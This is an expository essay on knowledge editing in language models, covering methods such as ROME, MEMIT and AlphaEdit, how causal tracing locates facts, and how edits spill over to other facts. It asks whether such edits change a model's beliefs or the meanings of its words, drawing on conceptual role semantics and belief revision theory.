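# Does Knowledge Editing in Language Models Change Beliefs or Word Meanings?

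## What does it mean to ask whether an edit changes a belief or a meaning?

Knowledge editing alters a trained language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that it gives a new answer about one fact. In the best-known example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues made a small change to the internal numbers of a model called GPT-J. The model then completed sentences about the Eiffel Tower as if the tower stood in Rome, even for prompts that looked nothing like the sentence used for the edit, such as a question about travelling there from Berlin.

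The edit changed some of the model's answers but not others. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of the same edit, most of them on the older model GPT-2. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave directions past the Colosseum. When given the text "The famous tower in Paris is called the", it still supplied "Eiffel Tower", and on one run it then added that the tower was in Rome.

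It is unclear how to describe a model in this condition. Perhaps it now believes that the tower is in Rome but has not adjusted its other beliefs. Perhaps the words "Eiffel Tower" now have a different meaning in the model. Or perhaps the edit has made the model so incoherent that it no longer believes or means anything definite when it produces those words.

### Models, facts and edits

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far (strictly, each next token, which is a word or a piece of one). It writes sentences by repeatedly choosing a likely word and adding it to the text. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network predicts the next word across enormous quantities of text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights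 whenever the prediction is poor. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes a further stage for chatbots, in which people rank alternative answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people prefer.

A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" because its weights, acting together on those words, make "Paris" the most likely continuation. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, from ICLR Blogposts, says that "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." Meng and colleagues would disagree, since they think they can find where the network stores a fact. Even if they are right, nobody wrote the fact there as a line of text that someone could look up and correct.

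A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained model meant to make it treat one new fact as true. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, in this case changing Paris to Rome. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, does this by rewriting weights in a single middle layer. To check the result, experimenters turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and see whether the model completes it with the new object. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used ROME's successor, MEMIT, to make the same edit in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

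A model could learn to answer "Rome" on that one prompt by parroting a sentence, so a successful edit must do more. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines success. The edited model must give the new answer to the exact query, and its answers must fit the new fact on every paraphrase and on every question "whose answer logically depends on" the old fact. On unrelated matters, it must behave exactly as before. By this standard, an edit fails if the model still lists the tower among the sights of Paris, even if it reliably answers "Rome" to a direct question. Many published tests have checked less than this. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), traditional tests cover the original prompt, paraphrases of it and unrelated prompts, and separate benchmarks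 were needed to check whether a change spreads to related facts.

Researchers who work on editing mostly describe it in terms of belief. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) says that a good edit should make the model express "the new belief" consistently. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) call model editing "essentially belief revision", which is the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should take in new information.

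Meng and colleagues draw a different contrast, between knowing a fact and merely saying it. They count a model as knowing a new fact if its answer survives changes of wording and context and if other facts stay the same. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the model should send visitors to Rome but should not move other tourist attractions there. These tests can distinguish a changed fact from a memorised sentence, but not a changed belief from a changed word meaning. Suppose someone began to use "the Eiffel Tower" as a name for some monument in Rome. She would answer consistently under paraphrase, tell you to go to Rome to see it, and still say that the Louvre is in Paris. She would therefore pass the tests without changing any of her beliefs about the iron tower in Paris.

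### Changing one's mind and changing one's words

The same question arises with human speakers, though it is usually easy to answer. Suppose a friend who has always agreed that whales are mammals begins to deny it. She may have read a crank book and come to think that whales lay eggs and breathe through gills. In that case she still means by "whale" and "mammal" what everyone else means, but she has changed her mind about whales and is now wrong. Alternatively, she may have started to use "mammal" only for furry animals that live on land. She still thinks that whales breathe air and suckle their young, so a zoologist could correct her use of "mammal" but none of her beliefs about whales.

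She says the same sentence either way. To find out which change took place, you have to ask her other questions, such as whether whales give milk, and look at the pattern of her answers.

*The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two cases in which people have firm judgements about whether a word's meaning has changed. If a doctor proposes a new test for polio because the theory of the disease has improved, nobody thinks the word "polio" has changed its meaning. But if someone proposes on political grounds that "bachelor" should cover women too, everybody can see that she is proposing a new meaning.

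With a person, we usually also know some history, such as a book she read or an argument she lost. An edit comes with very little history. Hase and colleagues complain that a request such as "The Space Needle is in London" reaches the model without a source, evidence or any conversation that would help to interpret it. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) is equally bare. It could mean that engineers have moved the tower, that Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome in the first place, or that the name now belongs to a different building. We can distinguish these readings only by how the model goes on to use the words.

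### Meaning as inferential role

Conceptual role semantics holds that a word means what it does because of its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences in which it takes part. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, grasping the word "brother" means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". The role includes more than the inferences someone actually draws. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, also counts the effects a thought would have had in different circumstances, but he excludes effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as any benefit of happy thoughts to the immune system.

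Some versions of the theory also count a word's links to perception and action. Inferential role semantics counts only links between sentences, so it is the natural version to try on a program that has learned from text. Arai and Tsugawa argue that a form of it is the right theory of meaning for language models. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who grounds meaning in the inferences speakers ought to make. Other philosophers ground it in the inferences a speaker is disposed to make. Editing experiments bear more directly on their form of the theory, because an edit changes dispositions and an experimenter can measure them. Editing GPT-J doesn't change what words mean in English, so the question is what they mean in the model, much as one can ask what the friend means by "mammal".

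Some inferences matter more than others to what a word means. In *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Boghossian (1994) is prepared to infer from "x is a dentist" that x makes a living by tending to other people's teeth, and also that x is probably rich. The inference about teeth looks like part of the meaning, since it is hard to see how someone who refused to draw it could mean dentist by "dentist". The inference about wealth looks like an opinion about dentists, because someone who met a few poor ones could drop it and still use the word exactly as before. An inference is meaning-constitutive if one must be disposed to draw it in order to mean a given thing by a word. If there are any such inferences, the one about teeth is a plausible example.

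The theory needs a line of this sort. If every inference counted towards meaning, the meanings of people's words would shift as their beliefs changed, because what people are prepared to infer depends on what they believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that no two speakers would mean the same thing, since no two share all their beliefs. The friend could never change her mind about whales without also changing what her words meant. We would also know, without an experiment, that every edit that altered an inference changed a meaning.

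Some defenders of the theory accept that meanings shift and require only that they stay similar enough. Critics reply that calling two sets of inferences similar requires saying which inferences they share, which already assumes shared concepts. Defenders also can't go to the opposite extreme and say that no inference counts, since that would mean abandoning the theory.

No one has managed to say which inferences determine a word's meaning and which only reflect beliefs. While defending inferential role semantics against an attempted refutation, Boghossian conceded that no one had given a systematic account of what makes an inference meaning-constitutive. LePore (1998) observes that different versions of the view pick out different inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry last revised in June 2026, still lists explaining how the information in a dictionary differs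 from that in an encyclopedia as an open challenge.

The dispute goes back to Rudolf Carnap and W. V. O. Quine in the mid-twentieth century. Carnap proposed separating the factual claims of a scientific language from its "meaning postulates", the sentences that are true by stipulation. Quine replied that a stipulation loses any special status once it is part of a theory, because scientists will revise it on the same grounds as anything else. He also objected that nobody had explained how a truth about meaning differs from a very firmly held belief. Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore later argued that if Quine was right, conceptual role semantics must be false. Boghossian answered that an inference can help constitute a meaning without being valid by virtue of meaning alone.

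Knowledge edits look like a new way to test the distinction between meaning and belief. Philosophers have mostly had to work with imagined cases, such as Hilary Putnam's suggestion that cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Real speakers are difficult test cases because they seldom change one inference at a time. The friend with the crank book, for example, revises her views on eggs, gills and milk together. An edit aims at one connection and is supposed to leave the others in place, and the experimenter can keep a copy of the unedited model. She can also choose which connection to edit, such as the tower's location, which seems to be no part of any definition, or the link from "vixen" to "female", which seems to be purely a matter of definition. If some inferences fix meaning and others only express belief, one might expect edits to the two kinds to have different results.

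Real edits are less clean than that. Friedman and Song compared the features active in Gemma-2-2B before and after they edited it to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A feature is a recurrent pattern of internal activity that a separate tool identifies. On the edited prompt, features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy appeared, while features for the French Revolution and French port cities disappeared. So the edit added many associations with Rome as well as the word itself. Yet in the LessWrong tests, the edited model still linked "the famous tower in Paris" to "Eiffel Tower", a connection that plainly should have changed.

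### The three readings

On the belief reading, the edited model's words mean what they meant before, but it used to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Paris and now believes that it is in Rome. When the model still talks as if the tower were in Paris, it has failed to update its other beliefs to fit the new one.

The meaning reading is that the edit changed what a word or concept means in the model. The edited model's output "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" then need not contradict its earlier output, just as the friend who uses "mammal" only for furry land animals does not contradict the zoologist.

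On the no-content reading, the edited state is too disordered for there to be a fact about what it represents. The model still produces sentences about the tower, but no single assignment of beliefs and meanings fits them best. This claim is narrower than Quine's. He held that there is "no fact of the matter" about whether any two expressions mean the same, whoever uses them. The no-content reading applies only to a model whose words had definite content before an edit damaged it.

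A fourth possibility is that the model had neither beliefs nor meanings before the edit. Hase and colleagues take the doubt about belief seriously but leave it open. A language model learns from text by many authors, and some researchers think it is best understood as a simulator of those authors, so any beliefs belong to whichever character it is simulating. Others treat it as a database, which has no aim of keeping its contents true or consistent. But the later stages of training push models towards truthful and consistent answers, and some philosophers think this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own.

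On meaning, Arai and Tsugawa quote Murray Shanahan's view that a model "has no notion of truth or falsehood", though they find it counterintuitive that models should produce language without meaning. If the sceptics are right that models have neither beliefs nor meanings, an edit changes only outputs, and we can't ask whether it changed a belief or a meaning. The three readings are alternatives only if the model had some beliefs, and meant something by its words, before the edit.

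## What does an edit change inside the model?

ROME changes one matrix in one layer of the network. After the edit, the words "Eiffel Tower" produce a different result at that layer, and later layers turn that result into "Rome". The arithmetic of this change determines which other sentences the edit will affect, so it helps to understand it before asking what the edited model believes or means.

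Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J hold a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token of the text. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each hidden state, and a feed-forward network adds the result of a calculation on that state alone. Neither step uses later tokens, so in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the hidden state at "Tower" depends only on "The Eiffel Tower". The model predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last token, "of", so anything computed at "Tower" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to "of".

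### Where the model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing, an experiment that measures how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer. The model runs three times. In the first run, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenters save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the answer depended on.

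Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a state just before the prediction helped, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward networks accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output the subject's properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the sentence.

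### Rewriting one entry

A feed-forward network consists mainly of two matrices. The first, together with a simple non-linear function, turns the hidden state into a long vector k, called the key. The second matrix, W, multiplies k to give another vector, the value Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which a key stands for a subject and its value for what the model has stored about that subject. An edit then needs a key for the Eiffel Tower and a value that will lead the model to output "Rome".

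To find the key, k*, they run the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short pieces of random text and average the keys at the name's last token. They average because the key varies a little with the text before the name.

The new value, v*, must be a vector that would make the rest of the network complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome" if the layer output it at "Tower". Gradient descent finds one by starting from a trial vector and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the probability of "Rome", while the model's weights stay fixed. The search also penalises any vector that alters how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Meng and colleagues describe this penalty as a control on "essence drift", meaning that the edit should change the tower's location but not what kind of thing it is.

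The last step changes the matrix so that k* retrieves v*:

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the old matrix and W' the new one. Wk* is the value the old matrix gives for the Eiffel Tower, so v* − Wk* is the correction needed. C records how the components of keys vary together across ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A row times a column is a single number, so the denominator only sets the scale. Multiplying W' by k* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v*.

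For any other key k, the same multiplication gives the old value Wk plus a share of the correction. The share is

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This number measures how similar k is to k*. The C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so the edit has less effect on how the model processes ordinary text. For every key, the edit adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk*, which is why the method's full name is Rank-One Model Editing.

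As a two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let k* be (1, 0). Suppose the old value for k* was (1, 0), standing for Paris, and the new one is (0, 1), standing for Rome. The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and each key receives a share of it equal to the key's first component. The edit therefore adds (−0.9, 0.9) to the old value of a prompt with key (0.9, 0.1), but only (−0.1, 0.1) to that of a prompt with key (0.1, 0.9).

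The edit affects prompts that produce a key similar to k*, and a prompt can be about the Eiffel Tower without producing one. "The famous tower in Paris is called the" doesn't name the tower, so its tokens may not produce such a key. That would explain why the edited model described on LessWrong still completed the prompt with "Eiffel Tower" and could then put the tower in Rome, since the name was by then part of the text. Meng and colleagues likewise report that edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

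The method works well within its range. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-J after each of 2,000 edits and found that the new object had become more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases on the edited prompt and 99.1% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, that object was still more probable than the new one 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. An edit also affects more than a single word of the model's output. When they edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described him as a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister and credited him with the first vaccine.

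### From ROME to the methods of 2026

ROME is now mainly of historical interest as a practical tool, because it handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT collects the keys of all the new facts in a matrix K₁ and the corrections they need in a matrix R, and changes W by

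Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the earlier matrix C multiplied by a large number that sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the edited key to retrieve exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall compromise between new facts and old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would give k* only half the shift and the key (0.9, 0.1) 0.45 of it.

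MEMIT spreads its edits across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It makes part of the correction at each layer, then recalculates what remains before moving to the next. When Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. When they applied ROME to the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

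*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a stricter safeguard by restricting the update to directions that have no effect on a large sample of protected keys, whose values should stay the same. It multiplies the update Δ by a projection matrix P for which Pk = 0 whenever k is a protected key, so that (W + ΔP)k = Wk. Suppose that (0.1, 0.9) is a protected key in the two-dimensional example. Its share of the shift drops from 0.1 to zero, and k* can still receive the whole shift. But the unprotected key (0.9, 0.1) still receives about 0.89, only slightly less than before. Protecting both keys would rule out any edit, because they span the plane.

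A real layer has thousands of dimensions and therefore far more room, but similar limits appear in practice. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced most of the original results and then tested the method with more edits and on newer models. It remained effective up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000, and its advantage was uneven on the newer models. Even within the original range, after 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama3-8B, the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include a neighbouring subject's key. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *AlphaEdit+*, found that the method also works less well when new knowledge conflicts strongly with the knowledge it is supposed to preserve, and they relax the restriction to handle such cases.

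Methods in this family are still widely used. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (November 2026) calls the approach a major paradigm for knowledge editing. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) lists many methods built on ROME and MEMIT. Among them, PMET also edits attention layers, PRUNE and AlphaEdit add constraints for long series of edits, and IFMET aims to improve results on complex reasoning. The older methods are still used as baselines. In a comparison from *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026), with 5,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, ROME succeeded on only 8.3% of the edited prompts, while MEMIT reached 96.4% and AlphaEdit 94.1%.

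*A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to edit. Some methods train a second network to predict the weight changes, while others leave the weights alone and keep the new facts in an external memory or in added neurons. Ordinary further training is also an option. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) presents a method that trains a model once to reason with edited facts, and criticises the ROME family for lacking "semantic understanding".

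### Editing before the question arrives

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all act at the last token of the subject's name. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", that token comes before the words that express the relation. The edited layer therefore outputs the same new vector whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city, height or architect. The search for v* used a prompt about location, so v* leads to "Rome" when a question about location follows. If the other questions still get the right answers, it is because later layers extract different information from the same vector.

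Edited models don't always give the right answers. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the German footballer Marco Reus. After ROME changed the model's answer about his citizenship to Britain, its answers about his wife and other matters also drifted towards Britain. To trace the cause, Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing with the noise on the relation words instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the states that mattered were at the last token of the relation, where information about the relation kept accumulating until about layer 36. ROME edits that model at around layer 17, at a token that comes before most of the relation. Some relation words can come before the name, as in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", but these contributed almost nothing.

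An edit at the subject's name tends to spread to other facts about that subject. RETS, a method from Liu and colleagues, instead edits at the last relation token in a later layer, where the hidden state reflects both the subject and the relation. This protected the subject's other facts much better, with scores more than 30% above those of the best existing methods. But an edit at the relation tends to spread to other subjects that share the relation. Prompts with the same relation and different subjects looked too much alike, so an edit to one footballer's citizenship could change another's. Liu and colleagues had to add a constraint to keep such prompts apart.

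An edit can also change the relation between two things. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) uses prompts such as "The relation between Lyon and Manila is", which the edited model should complete with "twin city". This is logically the same fact as "Manila is a twin city of Lyon". In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing the relation also changes the object the model gives, and vice versa. When they used ROME on GPT-J to change the relation, the model gave the new relation every time but the matching object only 31% of the time. Edits to the object carried over better. They scored 91% on the question about the relation, and about 75% when the question was rephrased.

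Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. ROME's formula suggests a more modest explanation for at least part of their result. Two sentences can express the same fact but produce different keys, and an edit made through one will then have little effect on the other.

### Editing where the fact is not stored

ROME's success looked like good evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, it compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer with how well ROME worked when editing that layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works by changing what is stored, the two should be correlated.

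Causal tracing results were essentially unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The edited layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers that ROME and MEMIT never edit, yet the edits worked. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the editing task more like causal tracing. Tracing never explained more than about an extra 3% of the variation.

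Causal tracing is still useful. As Hase and colleagues point out, it helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. But a successful edit at one layer doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one place can override information that builds up in others.

If so, the model may still store the old fact, and later work supports this. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single sparse mask, which switches off a small part of an edited network, restored the original answer for over 80% of the edits used to train it and 70% of edits it had not been trained on. ROME and MEMIT seem to work by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited subject, and switching off this effect brings back the old answer. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026)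 compared models before and after successful edits. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one. The pattern was much the same for ROME, MEMIT, ordinary further training, and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

### Predicting where an edit will spill over

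In the two-dimensional example, one could predict an edit's side effects by comparing keys beforehand. A similar method works in real models. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) take the hidden state at the last token of each fact's subject, from the last layer identified by causal tracing. They measure the angle between the states for two facts. The smaller the angle, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the model's answer about the other.

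Baser and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of facts, using five editing methods and three models. The similarity scores correlated strongly with how much the second answer shifted, at 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. An older measure, which compares the weight changes that training on each fact would produce, reached only 0.31 to 0.69. Some pairs had no apparent connection, such as a fact about politics and one about music. The correlations may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts. A random sample would presumably contain many more pairs with almost no shift, which are harder to rank.

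Overlap indicates how far an answer is likely to move, but not whether it should. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares the keys themselves and makes this point about neighbouring facts. An edit is more likely to transfer to a neighbouring fact with a similar key. This helps if that fact should change in a compatible way, but does harm if it needs a different answer.

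Edits also interfere with one another. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) calculates how much later ROME edits damage earlier ones. The damage to an earlier edit is the sum of the later corrections, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the earlier edit's key after adjustment by C⁻¹. If these similarities are all zero, there is no damage. Early edits are damaged most because more edits follow them.

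*EngramEdit* (2026) also has this problem, although its design is rather different. It stores new facts by changing vectors attached to short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, 48 of the 49 failures were among the 433 facts that shared one of these vectors with another edited fact.

### Does the mechanism favour belief or meaning?

ROME acts at the name, before the model has processed the rest of the question, and replaces the information the model retrieves for that name. This resembles changing a dictionary entry, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish the meaning reading.

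The same change to the weight matrix W could give the model a new belief about the Eiffel Tower or give the name a new meaning. If Meng and colleagues are right, the middle layers are where a model retrieves what it has learned about the tower, including its city. In such a model, having a new belief about the tower would consist at least partly in retrieving something new in response to its name. The model would also have to retrieve something new if "Eiffel Tower" had instead come to mean some monument in Rome.

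The penalty on "essence drift" is meant to preserve what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is while its location changes. It only keeps the likely continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" stable. These would stay much the same if the name now referred to a different tower, in Rome, so the penalty gives little reason to think that the edit changes a belief rather than the meaning of the name.

The location of an edit is also not evidence of whether it changed a belief or a word meaning, because the engineer chooses the location. ROME can make the model answer "Rome" by changing the matrix at the subject's last token, and RETS can do it by changing one at the end of the relation. It would be odd to say that the first changes the meaning of "Eiffel Tower" and the second changes a belief if the two edited models gave the same answers to everything. If their answers differ, as they did for Marco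 Reus, the difference is evidence about what each model believes or means.

The old answer survives in the network after an edit, but this doesn't show whether the edit changed a belief or the meaning of a word. People usually remember what they used to think after changing their minds, and how they used to use a word after redefining it.

If a friend stopped calling whales mammals, a neurologist who found the exact connections that had changed in her brain couldn't tell from them alone whether she had changed her mind about whales or started using a word differently. Her other answers would settle it, and the same is true of an edited model. We therefore need to know which of the model's other answers should change if it really has come to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

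## What ought to follow from an edited fact?

"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" entails very little by itself. To conclude that the tower is in Italy, we also have to assume that Rome is in Italy, and to conclude that it is no longer in Paris, we have to assume that nothing can be in both cities. People make such assumptions without noticing, and so do experimenters when they grade an edited model's answers. Before we can say that a model missed a consequence, we have to specify which other facts it should have combined with the edit.

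An edit could remove even the assumption about Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, treat location as transitive, so a tower in Rome is in whatever country Rome is in. They also discuss an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France, which should change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. A tower in Rome would then be in France.

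### The facts held fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, give a formal account of what should follow from an edit. They treat a model's knowledge as a set of propositions, K. The model knows a proposition if it gives the right completion with a probability above some threshold, for example "Argentina" after "Messi was born in". An edit E needs a "deduction anchor", a set A of old facts that stay true throughout the edit. These are the background assumptions. The consequences of the edit are then

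B(A ∪ E)

where B is the deductive closure, meaning everything that a set of propositions entails. Let D be the old beliefs that these consequences contradict. The edited model should know

K′ = B((K − D) ∪ E)

In words, it drops the beliefs in D, adds the edit, and accepts whatever follows.

Suppose the anchor includes the claims that everything in Rome is in Italy, everything in Paris is in France, and nothing is in both countries. The edit then entails that the tower is in Italy and therefore not in France or Paris. The model should drop its beliefs that the tower is in France and in Paris, but keep its belief about the tower's height, which conflicts with none of this.

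The difficulty comes when nobody states the anchor. Suppose the unedited model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that nothing in Rome is in France. The edit is consistent with either belief but not with both. Liu and colleagues prove that two easy ways of avoiding the choice fail for any edit like this.

One way is to hold nothing fixed, which they think most work on editing does implicitly. The edit then entails little more than paraphrases of itself. The model drops "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" but keeps the two beliefs that together entail it. The other way is to hold fixed every belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict, an assumption they find in the work of Cohen and colleagues. The anchor then includes both beliefs, so it contradicts the edit. Either way the result is a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every proposition.

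There is always a workable anchor, but logic doesn't determine which one to use. If we hold fixed that nothing in Rome is in France, the tower must have left France. If we hold fixed that the tower is still in France, then at least part of Rome is in France too. Everyone would choose the first because of what they know about towers and cities, since the edit doesn't specify which to use.

Real models don't start to accept every proposition. Liu and colleagues predict that models become less certain instead, because a model can't give a high probability to two conflicting answers to the same question. To test this, the researchers told models that one city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less confident in their top answer, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. The researchers put the claim in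 the prompt without changing the weights, so the result is evidence about how models treat a bare counterfactual claim, not about what ROME does. Some loss of confidence is also reasonable, since someone who hears on good authority that Madrid is near Tokyo should be less sure which country Madrid is in.

Their remedy is to describe an event that would make the new fact true. In one example, the musician Toko Yasuda was a professional violinist until 2023, took up the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. A reader can work out from this that she used to play the violin, but couldn't from the bare statement that she plays the piano. The description doesn't include how many hours a day she practises, so the right answer to a question about that is "I don't know". Models answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt contained the event description than when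 it contained only the bare fact.

After Liu and colleagues trained a model on event descriptions, it recognised only 32% of the questions that the descriptions left unanswered. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write the events, questions and answers, because nobody has a full set of deduction rules for ordinary language. Their standard for what ought to follow is therefore partly a language model's judgement.

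Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, give the example of the Eiffel Tower being dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. They forced an unedited model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to begin its reply with a new answer and then let it continue. For 95.6% of the facts, the model then contradicted the answer at least once. When the prompt included a story explaining the change, the figure fell to 6.6%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the stories included an explicit statement that the old answer was out of date, while the prompts without a story gave no reason to accept the new one. But the result fits the account in *EVEDIT*, because a story specifies which old beliefs the model should keep.

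### Giving up as little as possible

Logicians have a well-known answer to the question of which beliefs to keep, the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), *On the logic of theory change*. An agent who accepts a sentence that conflicts with her beliefs first gives up enough of them to remove the conflict, then adds the sentence and draws the consequences. By the principle of minimal change, she should give up as few beliefs as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), she should also prefer to give up beliefs that explain little, so she should normally give up a single factual claim before a law of nature. By this standard, the edited model should stop believing that the tower is in France and keep its beliefs about the geography of Rome.

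Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, calls it a dogma that belief revision rests on this principle. The formal rules of AGM are weaker than the principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rules for revision allow an agent to respond to any conflict by discarding all her old beliefs and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences.

Language models also don't reliably protect the beliefs that people would protect, and which belief a model would give up seems to depend on how one asks. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, gave models observations that conflicted with general facts, such as a kidney outside the abdomen. One could logically give up either the general fact or the assumption that nobody made a mistake. When asked which statement to revise, GPT-4 chose to revise "Kidney is located in the abdomen" rather than the statement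 that there was no mistake in the observation. But when asked for the best explanation of such observations, all the models usually preferred one that saved the general fact.

Minimal change also doesn't determine whether to adopt a new belief or a new meaning. AGM represents beliefs as sentences with fixed meanings, but a human listener can conclude that the speaker is using a word differently. If a friend told you that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, you could accept what she said by supposing that some building in Rome has the same name. You could then keep all your beliefs about the iron tower in Paris, so this might well be the smallest change available in terms of beliefs lost.

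### Learning about the world and learning that it has changed

Theorists of belief revision distinguish two reasons for accepting a new sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book, you can infer that there is no magazine. But if someone tells you that a book has just been put there, you can't, because the magazine may already have been there. The first case is revision, in which you learn more about an unchanged world, and the second is update, in which the world has changed. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) applies the distinction to documents. Correcting the English Wikipedia from editions in other languages is revision, and changing a report as its sources evolve is update.

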